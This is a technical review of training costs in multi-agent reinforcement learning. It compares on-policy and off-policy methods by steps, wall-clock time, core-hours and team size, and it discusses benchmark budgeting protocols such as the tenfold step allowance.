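The fastest recent methods that keep a buffer mostly control single robots. *FastTD3* (2025) combines TD3 with parallel simulation, very large batches and a critic that predicts a whole distribution of returns. It solves some humanoid tasks on which earlier algorithms took tens of hours or failed. Large batches address the dilution problem. If 1,000 copies each add one step and the next update draws 32,000 stored steps, a single gradient step brings the reuse back to 32. A graphics card processes that batch in much less than 1,000 times the time it needs for 32 steps. Large batches work better for methods that update after every step than for the SMAC set-up, which waits for whole episodes to finish and so can update far less often.

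Researchers now compare such methods by training time as well as by number of steps. *WarpSAC* (2026), for example, reports timed runs on four simulated robot tasks, in which its method reached 50 million steps in the same time as the earlier fast method FlashSAC or slightly less.

PPO can take less time to train than methods that need fewer samples. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC and a model-based method, TD-MPC2, on 18 single-agent control tasks with six seeds each. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps, but PPO often reached a good policy in less time. PPO ran 2,048 copies of the simulator in parallel, while the other two ran one each, as their standard versions do. The result therefore compares the methods as they are commonly run, and Hamed and colleagues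 leave open how parallel versions of SAC and TD-MPC2 would compare.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) narrowed that gap on simulated tasks with safety limits, running the simulator on the graphics card for every method. SAC and a safety-constrained version of it performed as well as their on-policy counterparts but processed about a third as many steps per second.

### Learning a model of the world

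Model-based methods need even fewer environment steps. They train a network to predict what will happen next, then plan with its predictions or train on them. This takes much more computation per real step, so the time formula has fewer steps but a far larger update term.

MAZero, a model-based method for teams, shows how large that term can get. Before every move, it searches a tree of possible futures, using its learned model to predict the result of each action. It also reruns the search from stored states to produce better training targets, which is called reanalysis. The search runs on CPUs but keeps calling the GPU for predictions, so data constantly move between the two.

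*MATCHA* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole process on the graphics card and replaces the usual tree search. A normal tree search moves from the root to a leaf, choosing a branch at each level, then goes back up to update the statistics. Graphics cards handle such step-by-step work badly. MATCHA instead keeps a running score for every unexplored leaf and picks one from the whole list in a single operation. With 350 simulated moves per search, this was 15 to 20 times faster than ordinary tree search on the same card.

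They timed each part of a training step on the SMAX map 3s_vs_5z with two graphics cards.

| Seconds per training step | Collecting data | Reanalysis | Updating the networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZero | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.084 | 0.402 |
| MATCHA | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

Across SMAX and Overcooked, MATCHA processed 77 environment steps per second, 16.3 times as many as MAZero's 4.7. It also learned from fewer steps than every other method tested on SMAX, Overcooked and MPE, including MAPPO, QMIX and MAZero, with five seeds each.

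The factor of 16.3 compares MATCHA with MAZero, not PPO. On SMAX, MATCHA ran at 64 steps per second, while JaxMARL's PPO finished 10 million steps in 10 minutes, or about 17,000 per second. The comparison is rough because the hardware and code differ, but to finish in the same 10 minutes, MATCHA would have to learn from about 38,000 steps, roughly 260 times fewer than PPO used. That is fewer than 1,000 battles of 50 steps.

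A slow simulator changes the comparison. Ye and colleagues also trained MATCHA on 3s_vs_5z in the original StarCraft II engine, where it won nearly 80% of battles after 250 minutes. MAZero and MAMBA, another model-based method, had won none by then, and they typically need a week or more to reach that win rate. For PPO, simulation alone would take about four hours for the usual 10 million steps, with eight copies of the game each running at 83 steps per second, the speed that the JaxMARL developers measured on a similar map.

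In another experiment, taking more gradient steps per environment step let MATCHA learn from fewer environment steps but made the run longer. On a fast simulator, these sample savings did not shorten training. Given the same training time, all settings performed about equally well, and those with fewer gradient steps were slightly ahead because the networks trained on more recent data.

The need to apply updates sequentially also limits the speedup from extra graphics cards. The common approach has every card collect data and compute a gradient, then averages the gradients into one update. Eight cards therefore collect eight times as much data per update and reuse it an eighth as much. MATCHA uses the cards to prepare batches in parallel but applies them one after another. This keeps the reuse constant and makes updating the bottleneck, as the table shows for two cards.

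Ye and colleagues also measured a way around the memory problem, which is to keep the buffer in main memory. This took 2.2 milliseconds per training step, compared with 0.05 for a buffer on the graphics card. That is tolerable when a step takes 15 milliseconds, but it would take up a larger share of the time in a method with quicker updates.

### When steps are expensive

A physical robot can't run faster than real time. At ten decisions per second, 2 million steps take 2.3 days and 20 million take 23 days, not counting repairs and battery changes. Training updates add almost nothing to these totals, so a method that needs ten times as many samples takes about ten times as long to train.

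Most robotics researchers avoid collecting training data on real robots by training in simulation. Jain and colleagues trained all their policies in a simulator that runs up to 150 times faster than its predecessor, then tested the best policy for each method and task in 160 trials on real robots. The robots supplied no training data, so none of the four methods needed robot time for training, however many samples it used. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes PPO as the standard choice for this kind of work, and often the only algorithm that popular software supports, because it scales easily with parallel simulation. Off-policy methods such as FastTD3 have recently started to produce policies that work on real humanoid robots too.

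When a simulator is too detailed to run quickly, extra gradient steps on stored data can shorten training, as Xu and colleagues suggested in 2024. The time formula shows when this happens. Let s be the time to simulate one episode and u the time for one update. If taking four updates per episode instead of one halves the number of episodes a team needs, the training time per original episode changes from s + u to (s + 4u)/2, which is shorter whenever s is more than twice u. If an update takes 20 milliseconds, the extra updates save time once an episode takes more than 40 milliseconds to simulate. With an episode time of 100 milliseconds, as in the example with one copy above, they would cut the run by a quarter. With 1,000 copies, the effective episode time is a tenth of a millisecond, and the same change would nearly double the run.

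Slow simulation doesn't always favour off-policy methods. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) compared PPO, A2C, SAC and TD3 in an air-combat simulator, with five seeds, 16 simulator copies and 500,000 steps per run. With one learning aircraft and a scripted wingman, PPO took 6.8 hours and the fastest method took 4.1. With two aircraft sharing a policy, the times were 6.3 and 3.1 hours. Every method had the same number of steps, so the difference in time probably comes from updating. PPO still produced the best policies in both set-ups, while TD3 improved early and then got worse. All four methods used the default settings of a standard library, so tuning might have changed the ranking.

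When teams of language models train, generating moves takes most of the computation. If a model writes 50 tokens (pieces of words) per second and each move takes 500 tokens, one move takes ten seconds, compared with a fraction of a millisecond for a small network that controls a StarCraft unit. Generating many games in parallel shortens the wait but uses just as much computation. Reusing old moves would therefore save computation if a team could learn from them reliably. No one seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that measures how much computation such teams need for fresh data compared with reused data.

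## How does the cost grow with the number of agents?

Most teams in the benchmarks so far have two to ten agents. Each extra agent multiplies the combinations of actions the team can take, enlarges the networks' inputs and fills memory faster. It also gives a shared network one more sample per environment step, which reduces the number of steps needed. Theorists have worked out how fast the number of samples must grow with team size in simple settings, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested teams of a hundred or even a thousand agents.

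### Joint actions

If each of n agents has A actions, the team has A^n joint actions.

| Agents | Joint actions, 5 actions each | Joint actions, 10 actions each | Individual actions to compare, 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10 billion | 100 |

For a single agent, every algorithm needs a minimum number of episodes in the worst case. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, give this lower bound, leaving out constants:

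episodes needed ≥ H³ × S × A / ε²

H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and ε is how far the learned policy's return may fall short of the best policy's. If a learner treats a team of n agents with A actions each as one agent, that agent has A^n actions. With ten actions each, going from two agents to ten therefore multiplies the minimum number of samples by 100 million.

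To see why, suppose ten agents play a one-step game with 10 billion joint actions, only one of which earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn nothing. A failed attempt rules out only that joint action, so the team must try about 5 billion on average. Ten separate learners would need as many attempts as one central learner. Most tasks are easier because a good action by one agent usually helps regardless of what the others do, and value decomposition relies on this structure.

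### Learning an equilibrium instead of the best policy

The number of samples can grow much more slowly if the agents only have to reach an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In Jin and colleagues' V-learning algorithm, each agent learns separately. It stores one value for each state and chooses actions with a bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing repeatedly among a few options. After each step, the agent moves the state's value towards the reward it received plus the value of the next state, and updates the bandit algorithm with the result. The bandit algorithm's guarantee holds however the payoffs change, including when they change because the other agents are learning.

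A table of Q-values for joint actions has S × A^n entries, while V-learning needs only S values per agent. The number of episodes V-learning needs depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has, and grows only logarithmically with the number of agents.

The guarantees differ by type of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently. In a correlated equilibrium, they may follow a shared random signal, much as drivers follow a traffic light, and no agent gains by deviating after it sees its instruction. A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker, requiring only that no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal.

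Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, independently reached similar results for the two correlated kinds of equilibrium. They also cite earlier proofs that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, even in a one-step game with two actions per player and no noise. Their third result covers potential games, in which the change in a single function equals what any agent gains by changing its own policy. Teams with one shared reward are the simplest case, because the team's return is that function.

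Their algorithm for potential games works in rounds. In each round, every agent learns a better policy by single-agent reinforcement learning while the others keep theirs fixed, and the agent with the largest gain switches to its new policy. A round takes about H³ × S × (sum of the action counts) / ε² episodes. Each switch raises the potential function by roughly ε, so there are at most about Φ/ε rounds, where Φ is the function's largest possible value.

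| Goal | Episodes, without constants and logarithms | Increase from 2 to 10 agents, 10 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint policy, with the team treated as one agent | At least H³ S A^n / ε² | 100 million times |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | H⁵ S A / ε² | None |
| Correlated equilibrium | H⁵ S A² / ε² | None |
| Nash equilibrium for a team with one reward | Φ H³ S × (sum of action counts) / ε³ | 5 times |

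An equilibrium can be a poor result for a team. In the penalty game from the 2021 benchmark, two players who both choose the middle action earn 2. Neither gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the best pair of actions earns 10. Much of the reduction in samples comes from accepting equilibria like this one.

### Why the bounds do not rank PPO and QMIX

The theorems assume a finite number of states and that every agent can see the full state. In a battle, the number of states, S, grows exponentially with the number of units, so a bound stated in terms of S can hide that growth. If each of ten units can stand in 100 places, their positions alone give 10^20 states. Jin and colleagues do not cover partial observation, which affects every SMAC unit.

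The formulas are also far too loose to predict how many episodes a training run will need. With 50 steps per episode, 1,000 states, ten actions and an allowed error of 5, the bound for a coarse correlated equilibrium is 125 billion episodes, ignoring constant factors. MAPPO often learns a SMAC battle, which is a much larger problem, in a few hundred thousand episodes.

The theorems don't apply to PPO or QMIX. IPPO resembles V-learning in that each agent learns state values and adjusts its own policy, but it uses neural networks and has no comparable guarantee. IPPO doesn't store values for joint actions, and QMIX avoids the A^n table through value decomposition, so the bounds give no reason to expect either to need fewer samples than the other.

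### Memory and computation

In SMAC, a marine's observation has five numbers for each enemy, five for each teammate and five about the marine itself and where it can move. The smallest map, 3m, has three marines on each side, which gives 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 5 = 30 numbers. On 27m_vs_30m, the same calculation gives 285. A larger team therefore has more observations, and each one is longer.

The table uses the memory formula from the discussion of graphics cards, with four bytes per number. It compares a replay buffer, assumed to reserve space for each battle's full time limit, with the 3,200 steps that Yu and colleagues collected for one PPO batch.

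| | 3m | 27m_vs_30m | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agents | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| Numbers in one observation | 30 | 285 | 9.5 |
| Numbers in all observations at one step | 90 | 7,695 | 86 |
| Numbers in the global state | 48 | 1,170 | 24 |
| Time limit in steps | 60 | 180 | 3 |
| Observations in a buffer of 5,000 episodes | 0.11 GB | 27.7 GB | 257 |
| Observations in a PPO batch of 3,200 steps | 1.2 MB | 98 MB | 86 |

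With nine times as many agents, the replay buffer needs 257 times as much memory, because each agent's observations also get larger and battles last longer. Storing the global state adds 4.2 GB on the larger map. The PPO batch also grows steeply, but on that map it is 281 times smaller than the buffer and fits on an ordinary graphics card.

The networks grow in different ways:

- **IPPO** has a policy and a value function that each take one observation, so only their first layers grow.
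- **MAPPO** also gives its value function global information. That means 1,170 numbers on 27m_vs_30m if it uses the state, or 7,695 if it joins all the observations, which Yu and colleagues found to work badly.
- **QMIX** needs a weight from each agent's value to each unit of its mixing network, so 32 units need 864 weights for 27 agents. Another network generates those weights from the state. If that network is a single linear layer, it has about 4,600 weights on 3m and a million on 27m_vs_30m.
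- **MADDPG** trains a critic for every agent, and each critic sees all the observations and actions. The total input therefore grows with the square of the team size even when each observation stays the same size.

Memory use also depends on how the software stores observations. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), agents assign jobs to servers, with as many agents as servers. Each observation contains seven numbers per server, two per arriving job and three about the agent itself. With 100 agents, storing every agent's observation separately for a million steps would take 361 GB. But 900 of the 903 numbers are the same for every agent, so storing those once per step would cut the total to 4.8 GB.

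Limiting what agents can see also helps. For its tests in the foraging environment LBF, *Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2025) limits each agent's observation to items within two squares. An observation then covers at most 25 items, or 75 numbers, whether the team has 32 agents or 128.

### More samples from each step

With parameter sharing, a million environment steps give the network three million samples on 3m and 27 million on 27m_vs_30m. A simulator step takes more computation with a larger team, but usually less than running a separate simulator for every agent.

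The samples from one step overlap, however. If every pair of them has a correlation c, then averaging them reduces noise as much as this number of independent samples would:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

When c is 0.1, three agents are worth 2.5 independent samples, 27 are worth 7.5, and 1,000 are worth 9.9. The limit is 1/c, or ten, however large the team. If c is zero, each agent is worth one independent sample.

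The correlation depends on the task. Agents at opposite ends of a large warehouse may have almost unrelated experiences, at least if each is rewarded for its own deliveries. In a small battle with one team reward, the noise that teammates add to each agent's gradient is largely shared by the whole team.

### Results from 3 to 1,024 agents

Sable is a network that chooses all agents' actions together and trains with PPO's loss. It builds on the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which uses attention to compare data from every pair of agents. With 1,024 agents, attention makes 1,024 times as many comparisons as with 32. Sable replaces attention with retention, which passes a running summary from one agent to the next, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

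Before the largest tests, Mahjoub and colleagues compared Sable with on-policy and off-policy methods on 45 tasks, with ten seeds each and 40 tuning trials per method and task. All methods had the same number of environment steps, but the off-policy ones took about 15 times as many gradient steps. The table shows the tasks that come in several team sizes, scored by the interquartile mean over training (higher is better). HASAC is an off-policy method for continuous actions that combines SAC with HAPPO's way of updating agents one after another.

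| Task | Agents | Sable | MAPPO | IPPO | Off-policy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, continuous actions | 3 | −5.60 | −8.16 | −10.02 | HASAC −5.71 |
| | 5 | −17.15 | −23.65 | −23.47 | HASAC −18.96 |
| | 10 | −38.81 | −42.25 | −42.52 | HASAC −51.13 |
| SMAX, random armies | 5 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.63 | QMIX 1.61 |
| | 10 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.38 | QMIX 1.41 |
| | 20 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 0.89 | QMIX 0.87 |

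On Spread, HASAC beats MAPPO with three and five agents but clearly loses with ten. This is consistent with QPLEX falling to last place on Spread with eight agents, and with Li and colleagues' argument about extrapolation error. On SMAX, QMIX matches MAPPO with five units but is well behind with 20. But on-policy IPPO falls just as far behind, so MAPPO's central information may have mattered more than its fresh data in the larger teams.

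In Connector, a task where agents draw paths across a grid without blocking one another, the gap between Sable and the others also widens with team size. With three agents, Sable scored 0.85 and IPPO 0.83. With 23 agents, Sable scored 0.69 and IPPO 0.26. The size of the 23-agent gap is uncertain, because a separate test of each run's best policy gave IPPO 0.67. IPPO's training curves never rose above 0.43, so the two measurements probably differ in some way other than timing.

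To test the largest teams, Mahjoub and colleagues used LBF with 32, 64 and 128 agents and a new environment, Neom, with 32, 512 and 1,024. LBF became too slow to simulate beyond 128 agents. In Neom, the agents must reproduce a repeating pattern together. Each agent sees only whether its own position is correct and which actions it has taken, and all agents share one reward.

| | Sable | MAT | IPPO |
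|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second at 512 agents | Up to 6.5 times MAT's | – | Not given |
| Memory at 1,024 agents | Similar growth to IPPO's | Over 80 GB, so it could not run | Lowest, with much smaller networks |
| Learning with many agents | Stable, slightly better than MAT | Slightly worse than Sable | High at first, then declining |

At 1,024 agents, Sable's return stayed at about 25, which Mahjoub and colleagues interpret as 40% to 50% of the agents being in the right place. IPPO's collapse may be partly due to its settings. According to an earlier version of the study, the large tasks ran too slowly for tuning, so every method reused settings from a foraging task with three agents and Neom tasks with 16. The tests did not include MAPPO or QMIX, so they provide no evidence about replay in teams of hundreds. Sable also has to share information between agents while they act, so it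 can't be used where each agent must act on its own observations.

InstaDeep's *Oryx* (2025), a related method, can learn offline for larger teams from a fixed dataset. It combines Sable's network with updates designed to limit extrapolation error, and the company reports stable performance with 50 agents. This result does not count the samples collected to build the dataset.

### Teams whose members barely interact

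Training can become almost independent of team size if the agents don't affect one another's movements. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies fleets that must reach a set of targets, such as delivery vehicles in a city. Its method, SALT, trains one policy to travel from any place to any target and uses the policy's estimated travel costs to match agents with targets at the lowest total cost. Only the matching depends on fleet size. Solving it exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of agents, so 100 vehicles need about 125 times as much matching computation as 20.

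One experiment used a grid world with random disturbances and teams of 2 to 128 agents, with the grid enlarged to match the team. It measured how many interactions each method needed before a given share of agents reached their targets, counting each agent's action separately and using five seeds. With SALT combined with PPO, more than 99% of agents reached their targets at every team size. With MAPPO, a team of eight agents did not reach 70% within 2 billion interactions, or 250 million environment steps. Where both methods reached the same level, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions.

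Pezzetti and colleagues attribute MAPPO's failure to the exponential growth of the joint state-action space. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues' MAPPO won 93.8% of its StarCraft battles with 27 marines after at most 10 million environment steps, or 270 million agent samples. Dividing targets among identical agents may be a particularly hard coordination problem for MAPPO, and SALT solves that part with an exact matching algorithm. SALT's theory excludes collisions and strong interactions, so it would not apply to a StarCraft battle.

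On a road map of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections, a SALT policy trained with 20 vehicles worked for fleets of 1 to 100 without retraining. Its median travel time was 15% to 21% shorter than with a standard shortest-path rule. Pezzetti and colleagues did not run MAPPO or the other multi-agent methods on this map because they expected them to need too much computation.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) uses a similar separation for buildings that share a constraint. It trains one PPO policy for each of two building types, for a million steps each. Training took 26.7 minutes on a 16-core processor and used about 5 GB of memory. The same two policies served every team from 7 to 1,000 agents, whereas a critic that takes the joint state and action as input would need retraining whenever the number of agents changed.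 The agents coordinate by agreeing on a common multiplier, which sets how heavily they weigh the shared constraint.

Agents that get in one another's way are harder to treat separately. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026), agents cross a crowded map and receive a new destination whenever they reach the last one. On small maps, the learned policy completed 1% to 5% fewer trips per step than the planning algorithm RHCR at every team size from 8 to 64. Each agent completed about a fifth fewer trips in the team of 64 than in the team of eight. With 600 agents on a dense map, the policy completed 9.8 trips per step and RHCR completed 0.9, because nearly every RHCR planning call hit its ten-second limit. Other planners did about as well as the policy, and the best completed 10.4.

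### OpenAI's large training runs

Long before these studies, OpenAI used far more data and computing power to train much smaller teams. It trained OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 team, over ten months. According to Berner and colleagues, the system learned from batches of about 2 million frames every two seconds. At that rate, it would take less than three hours to process 10 billion frames, which is the number of steps in the longest Hanabi runs. At its largest, the system used 172,800 processor cores to play games and 1,536 graphics cards to train the network.

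Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of up to three hiders and three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The agents went through six phases of strategy, each of which forced the other side to adapt. Hiders learned to build shelters, and seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The default run reached the fourth phase, in which hiders keep the ramps away from seekers, after 31.7 billion frames and 34 hours. Halving the batch from the default 64,000 chunks of experience hardly changed the number of frames needed, but runs with 16,000 or fewer never reached the fourth phase.

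Both projects used PPO, and neither tested an off-policy method on the same task. With so few agents, joint actions and memory per agent can't account for most of the samples the projects used. Dota games last about 20,000 steps, compared with at most 400 in a SMAC battle, and in both projects the opponents kept improving, so the agents had to keep learning new responses.

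## What should be held equal when the two kinds of method are compared?

When researchers compare an on-policy method with an off-policy one, the point at which they stop training can decide which does better. They can give both methods the same number of environment steps, gradient updates, wall-clock hours or processor hours, or they can train each one until it stops improving. Each choice suits a different practical question and tends to favour one kind of method, so a fair comparison usually needs more than one.

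### Five ways to set a budget

Comparing methods at equal environment steps shows how much each learns from the same amount of experience. This is the right measure when experience is hard to collect, as with physical robots and slow simulators. It usually favours off-policy methods at small budgets, because they reuse their data more. Because it ignores computation, a researcher can improve a method's score by taking more gradient steps per environment step. Stopping early also favours methods that learn quickly at first. On SMAC's MMM2 map, QMIX led MAPPO at a small budget but trailed it after the full run.

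A comparison also needs to define what counts as a step. In the five-against-five contest used by Hawili and colleagues, one game step contains ten agent steps. They count budgets in game steps, so their 40-million-step run would be 400 million steps if counted in agent steps.

Comparing methods after the same number of gradient updates holds the amount of optimisation constant. This favours on-policy methods, because a researcher can collect any amount of fresh data between updates. The work in each update also depends on the batch size. An update with a batch ten times larger is more accurate and takes more computation, but still counts as one update. Equal updates are therefore most useful for comparing methods that train on batches of the same size.

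Comparing methods at equal wall-clock time shows which one gives the better policy in a given amount of time on a particular machine. This comparison favours PPO when the simulator is fast, sometimes by a wide margin. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) reports an example with a single simulated underwater robot. PPO ran 20 million steps in 7.3 minutes. The three off-policy methods ran only 1.8 to 9 million steps each, but SAC took 34.4 minutes and TD3 took 81.8.

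The result of a comparison depends on the hardware, the software and the number of simulator copies, so a researcher can make one method look better by optimising its code and leaving the other at its defaults. The choice of statistic also matters. Hamed and colleagues highlighted the best of each method's six runs when they plotted their single-agent results against time, but showed the mean when they plotted them against steps. Differences between the two plots therefore reflect both the change of axis and the choice of the best run.

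*FlashSAC* (2026), a study of fast off-policy robot control, times the simulator and the learning algorithm separately and adds the results. It measures the simulator on every task but the algorithm on only two, one with numerical state data as input and one with images, and uses those two times for all the other tasks. This works for single robots of similar complexity but would work badly for StarCraft, where larger teams also have longer observations.

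Core-hours measure how much processor time an experiment uses. Spreading a simulator over 64 cores shortens the run but doesn't reduce the core-hours, so PPO's advantage from parallel copies is smaller by this measure than by running time. Core-hours don't give a fair comparison when methods use different hardware, since moving the simulator to a graphics card removes most of them. Energy use can be compared across processors and graphics cards. A 500-watt graphics card that runs for one hour uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours, and a 300-watt processor that runs for five hours uses 1.5. Both measures can understate the computing used if researchers leave out the search for good settings.

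Training until progress stops shows which method ends up best when the amount of training doesn't matter, and it favours methods that learn slowly but keep improving. It is hard to tell when progress has stopped, though. Hawili and colleagues' strongest baseline looked hopeless after 40 million steps but not after 250 million, and a run of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game would have looked finished if it had ended during a stretch of little change between two phases of strategy.

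### One pair of curves, several winners

Suppose two methods train on the same battle in a fast simulator, where the on-policy method runs 10 million steps per hour and the off-policy method runs 1 million. These numbers are invented.

| Environment steps | On-policy win rate | Hours needed | Off-policy win rate | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 0.1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 million | 20% | 0.2 | 70% | 2 |
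| 5 million | 45% | 0.5 | 78% | 5 |
| 10 million | 70% | 1 | 80% | 10 |
| 20 million | 85% | 2 | 80% | 20 |
| 40 million | 90% | 4 | 80% | 40 |

The next table applies different budget rules to the same curves. It assumes the off-policy method takes one gradient step per 50-step battle and uses 8 processor cores, while the on-policy method takes ten gradient steps per batch of 10,000 environment steps and uses 64 cores. The slow simulator adds four hours per million steps for both methods.

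| What is equal | On-policy | Off-policy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million steps | 20% | 70% | Off-policy |
| 40 million steps | 90% | 80% | On-policy |
| 40,000 gradient updates | 90% | 70% | On-policy |
| 1 hour, fast simulator | 70% | 50% | On-policy |
| 10 hours, slow simulator | 24% | 70% | Off-policy |
| 64 core-hours, fast simulator | 70% | 79% | Off-policy |
| Nothing: 20 million steps against 2 million | 85% | 70% | On-policy |

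After an hour each on the fast simulator, the on-policy method leads by 20 points. With equal core-hours instead, the off-policy method runs for eight hours to the on-policy method's one and leads by 9 points.

The gap in sample efficiency also depends on the target win rate. To win half its battles, the on-policy method needs 6 million steps, six times as many as the off-policy method. To win 80%, it needs about 17 million against 10 million, only 1.7 times as many. The off-policy method never reaches 85%.

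A comparison by steps or hours to a target needs a stated target and a rule for methods that miss it. *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2026), a study of learning from fixed datasets, measures the time each method needs to reach 95% of a baseline's final performance. Some methods never reached 100%, and leaving out those runs or counting their full length would have biased the averages.

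### The tenfold allowance as a standard

Giving on-policy methods ten times as many steps as off-policy methods began as a design choice in the nine-algorithm benchmark of 2021. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) proposed it as a default for the field in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*.

"Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL" examined how 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, published from 2016 to 2022, tested their algorithms. The most common practice was to train for 2 million steps and test on 32 episodes every 10,000 steps. The paper recommends these settings for off-policy methods, and 20 million training steps with the same test interval for on-policy methods.

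A shared default was needed because papers reported very different results for QMIX on MMM2, and differences in training length explained part of the spread. A fixed rule also stops researchers from choosing whichever budget suits their new method. To justify giving on-policy methods ten times as many steps, Gorsane and colleagues repeated the 2021 argument that on-policy training with modern simulators typically doesn't take much longer in real time, even with the extra steps. An equal budget of 2 million steps would also have stopped many on-policy methods long before they finished learning.

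The main objection to this rule, as with the 2021 benchmark, is that it assumes the gap a comparison should measure. In the invented example, it turns the on-policy method's 50-point deficit at 2 million steps into a 15-point win. On SMAC, Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO could match QMIX with the same number of steps, so the rule allows PPO far more steps than it needs on those maps.

A single factor also can't suit every simulator. Gorsane and colleagues justified the short 2-million-step default partly by the heavy computation SMAC requires, but the tenfold allowance by the speed of modern simulators. These reasons conflict on SMAC, where simulation alone would take about 14 hours for an on-policy run on the corridor map. For the underwater robot, the allowance would be too small if the aim is equal time, because PPO could have run about 220 million steps in the 81.8 minutes that TD3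 took.

The protocol's headline score comes from the best policy found during training, which researchers retest on 320 new episodes. With a test every 10,000 steps, an off-policy run has 200 policies to choose from and an on-policy run has 2,000. Retesting removes the luck of the first test, but if policy quality fluctuates during training, the on-policy run still has ten times as many chances to produce an unusually good policy. If battles last 50 steps, the on-policy run's 2,000 tests also take 3.2 million steps, more than the off-policy run uses for all its training.

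Sample efficiency is easier to see under the protocol than in the 2021 benchmark. The benchmark tested on-policy methods at intervals ten times as long as those for off-policy methods. The protocol uses the same interval for both, so the first 200 tests of an on-policy run cover 2 million steps, the length of an off-policy run. Gorsane and colleagues also recommend plotting sample-efficiency curves. If the full curves are published, readers can compare the methods after equal numbers of steps, even if the headline table doesn't.

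The first tenth of a long run can understate what a method would achieve if researchers tuned it for the short budget, because many settings depend on the planned length of the run. For example, QMIX explores for a set number of steps, and PPO's best learning rate for 20 million steps may be too low for 2 million.

### Budgets set from the learning curves

The benchmark in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sets the budgets according to what the methods need on each task. The agents are radio links between neighbouring vehicles on a simulated motorway. Every millisecond, each link picks one of four radio channels and one of four power levels, one of which is effectively off. Links that choose the same channel interfere with one another. The shared reward rises with the data rates and with the delivery of each vehicle's status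 messages.

The study compares four off-policy methods (independent Q-learning, a variant of it, VDN and QMIX) with four on-policy ones (IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C and MAPPO), using five seeds per task. For each type of task and each kind of method, Wang and colleagues used the learning curves to choose a number of steps that seemed long enough for performance to settle.

| Task | Off-policy steps | On-policy steps | Ratio |
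|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, fixed vehicle positions | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Many decisions, fixed vehicle positions | 0.75 million | 5 million | 6.7 |
| Many decisions, positions that vary between episodes | 1.5 million | 10 million | 6.7 |

They then compared computing time. In the task with 16 agents, varying positions and a full view of the network, an off-policy run took 17.5 to 23.9 core-hours and an on-policy run took 13.1 to 26.4 on the same hardware. The extra steps therefore did not systematically give on-policy methods more computing time. That works out to 12 to 16 core-hours per million steps for the off-policy methods and 1.3 to 2.6 for the on-policy ones. If computing time grows in proportion to steps, giving the off-policy methods 10 million steps as well would have taken 117 to 159 core-hours per run.

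The on-policy methods clearly outperformed the off-policy methods in that task. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a strong reference method scores 1, the off-policy methods scored 0.33 to 0.38, the two A2C methods 0.58 and 0.59, and the two PPO methods 0.84 and 0.85.

A separate experiment in the same study gives some evidence that the larger budget didn't produce this result. With 5 million steps instead of 10 million, IPPO scored 0.81 and MAPPO 0.82, so halving the budget lowered their scores by 2 to 4 points out of a lead of more than 45. When agents saw only local information, the two PPO methods scored the same with either budget. But 5 million steps is still more than three times the 1.5 million allowed to the off-policy methods, and Wang and colleagues don't give scores for both kinds of method at 1.5 million. They do report that the PPO methods passed the best off-policy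 scores early in training.

The inputs affected the scores more than the step budget did. Removing information that an agent couldn't observe locally raised independent Q-learning's score from 0.35 to 0.55 and VDN's from 0.35 to 0.60, with no extra steps.

### The risk in choosing after seeing the curves

A researcher who sets the training budget after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, stop a competing method while its progress has temporarily stalled or let a favoured method run until it scores higher. The reported score then depends on a choice that readers can't reproduce from a rule.

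Wang and colleagues guard against this by checking that no algorithm's average score changed by more than 0.05 over the last 10% of each run. That is a reasonable sign that learning had slowed, but it is a weaker test for the off-policy methods, because their last 10% is 150,000 steps, compared with a million for the on-policy methods. An off-policy method that scores 0.35 after gaining 0.05 in its last 150,000 steps might improve a good deal with another million.

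The off-policy methods also reduced their share of random actions over 1.2 million of the 1.5 million steps. A run that levels off just after exploration ends may lack new experience rather than have reached its limit, and a longer run with longer exploration could give a different result. Longer exploration made a large difference for QMIX on some hard SMAC maps.

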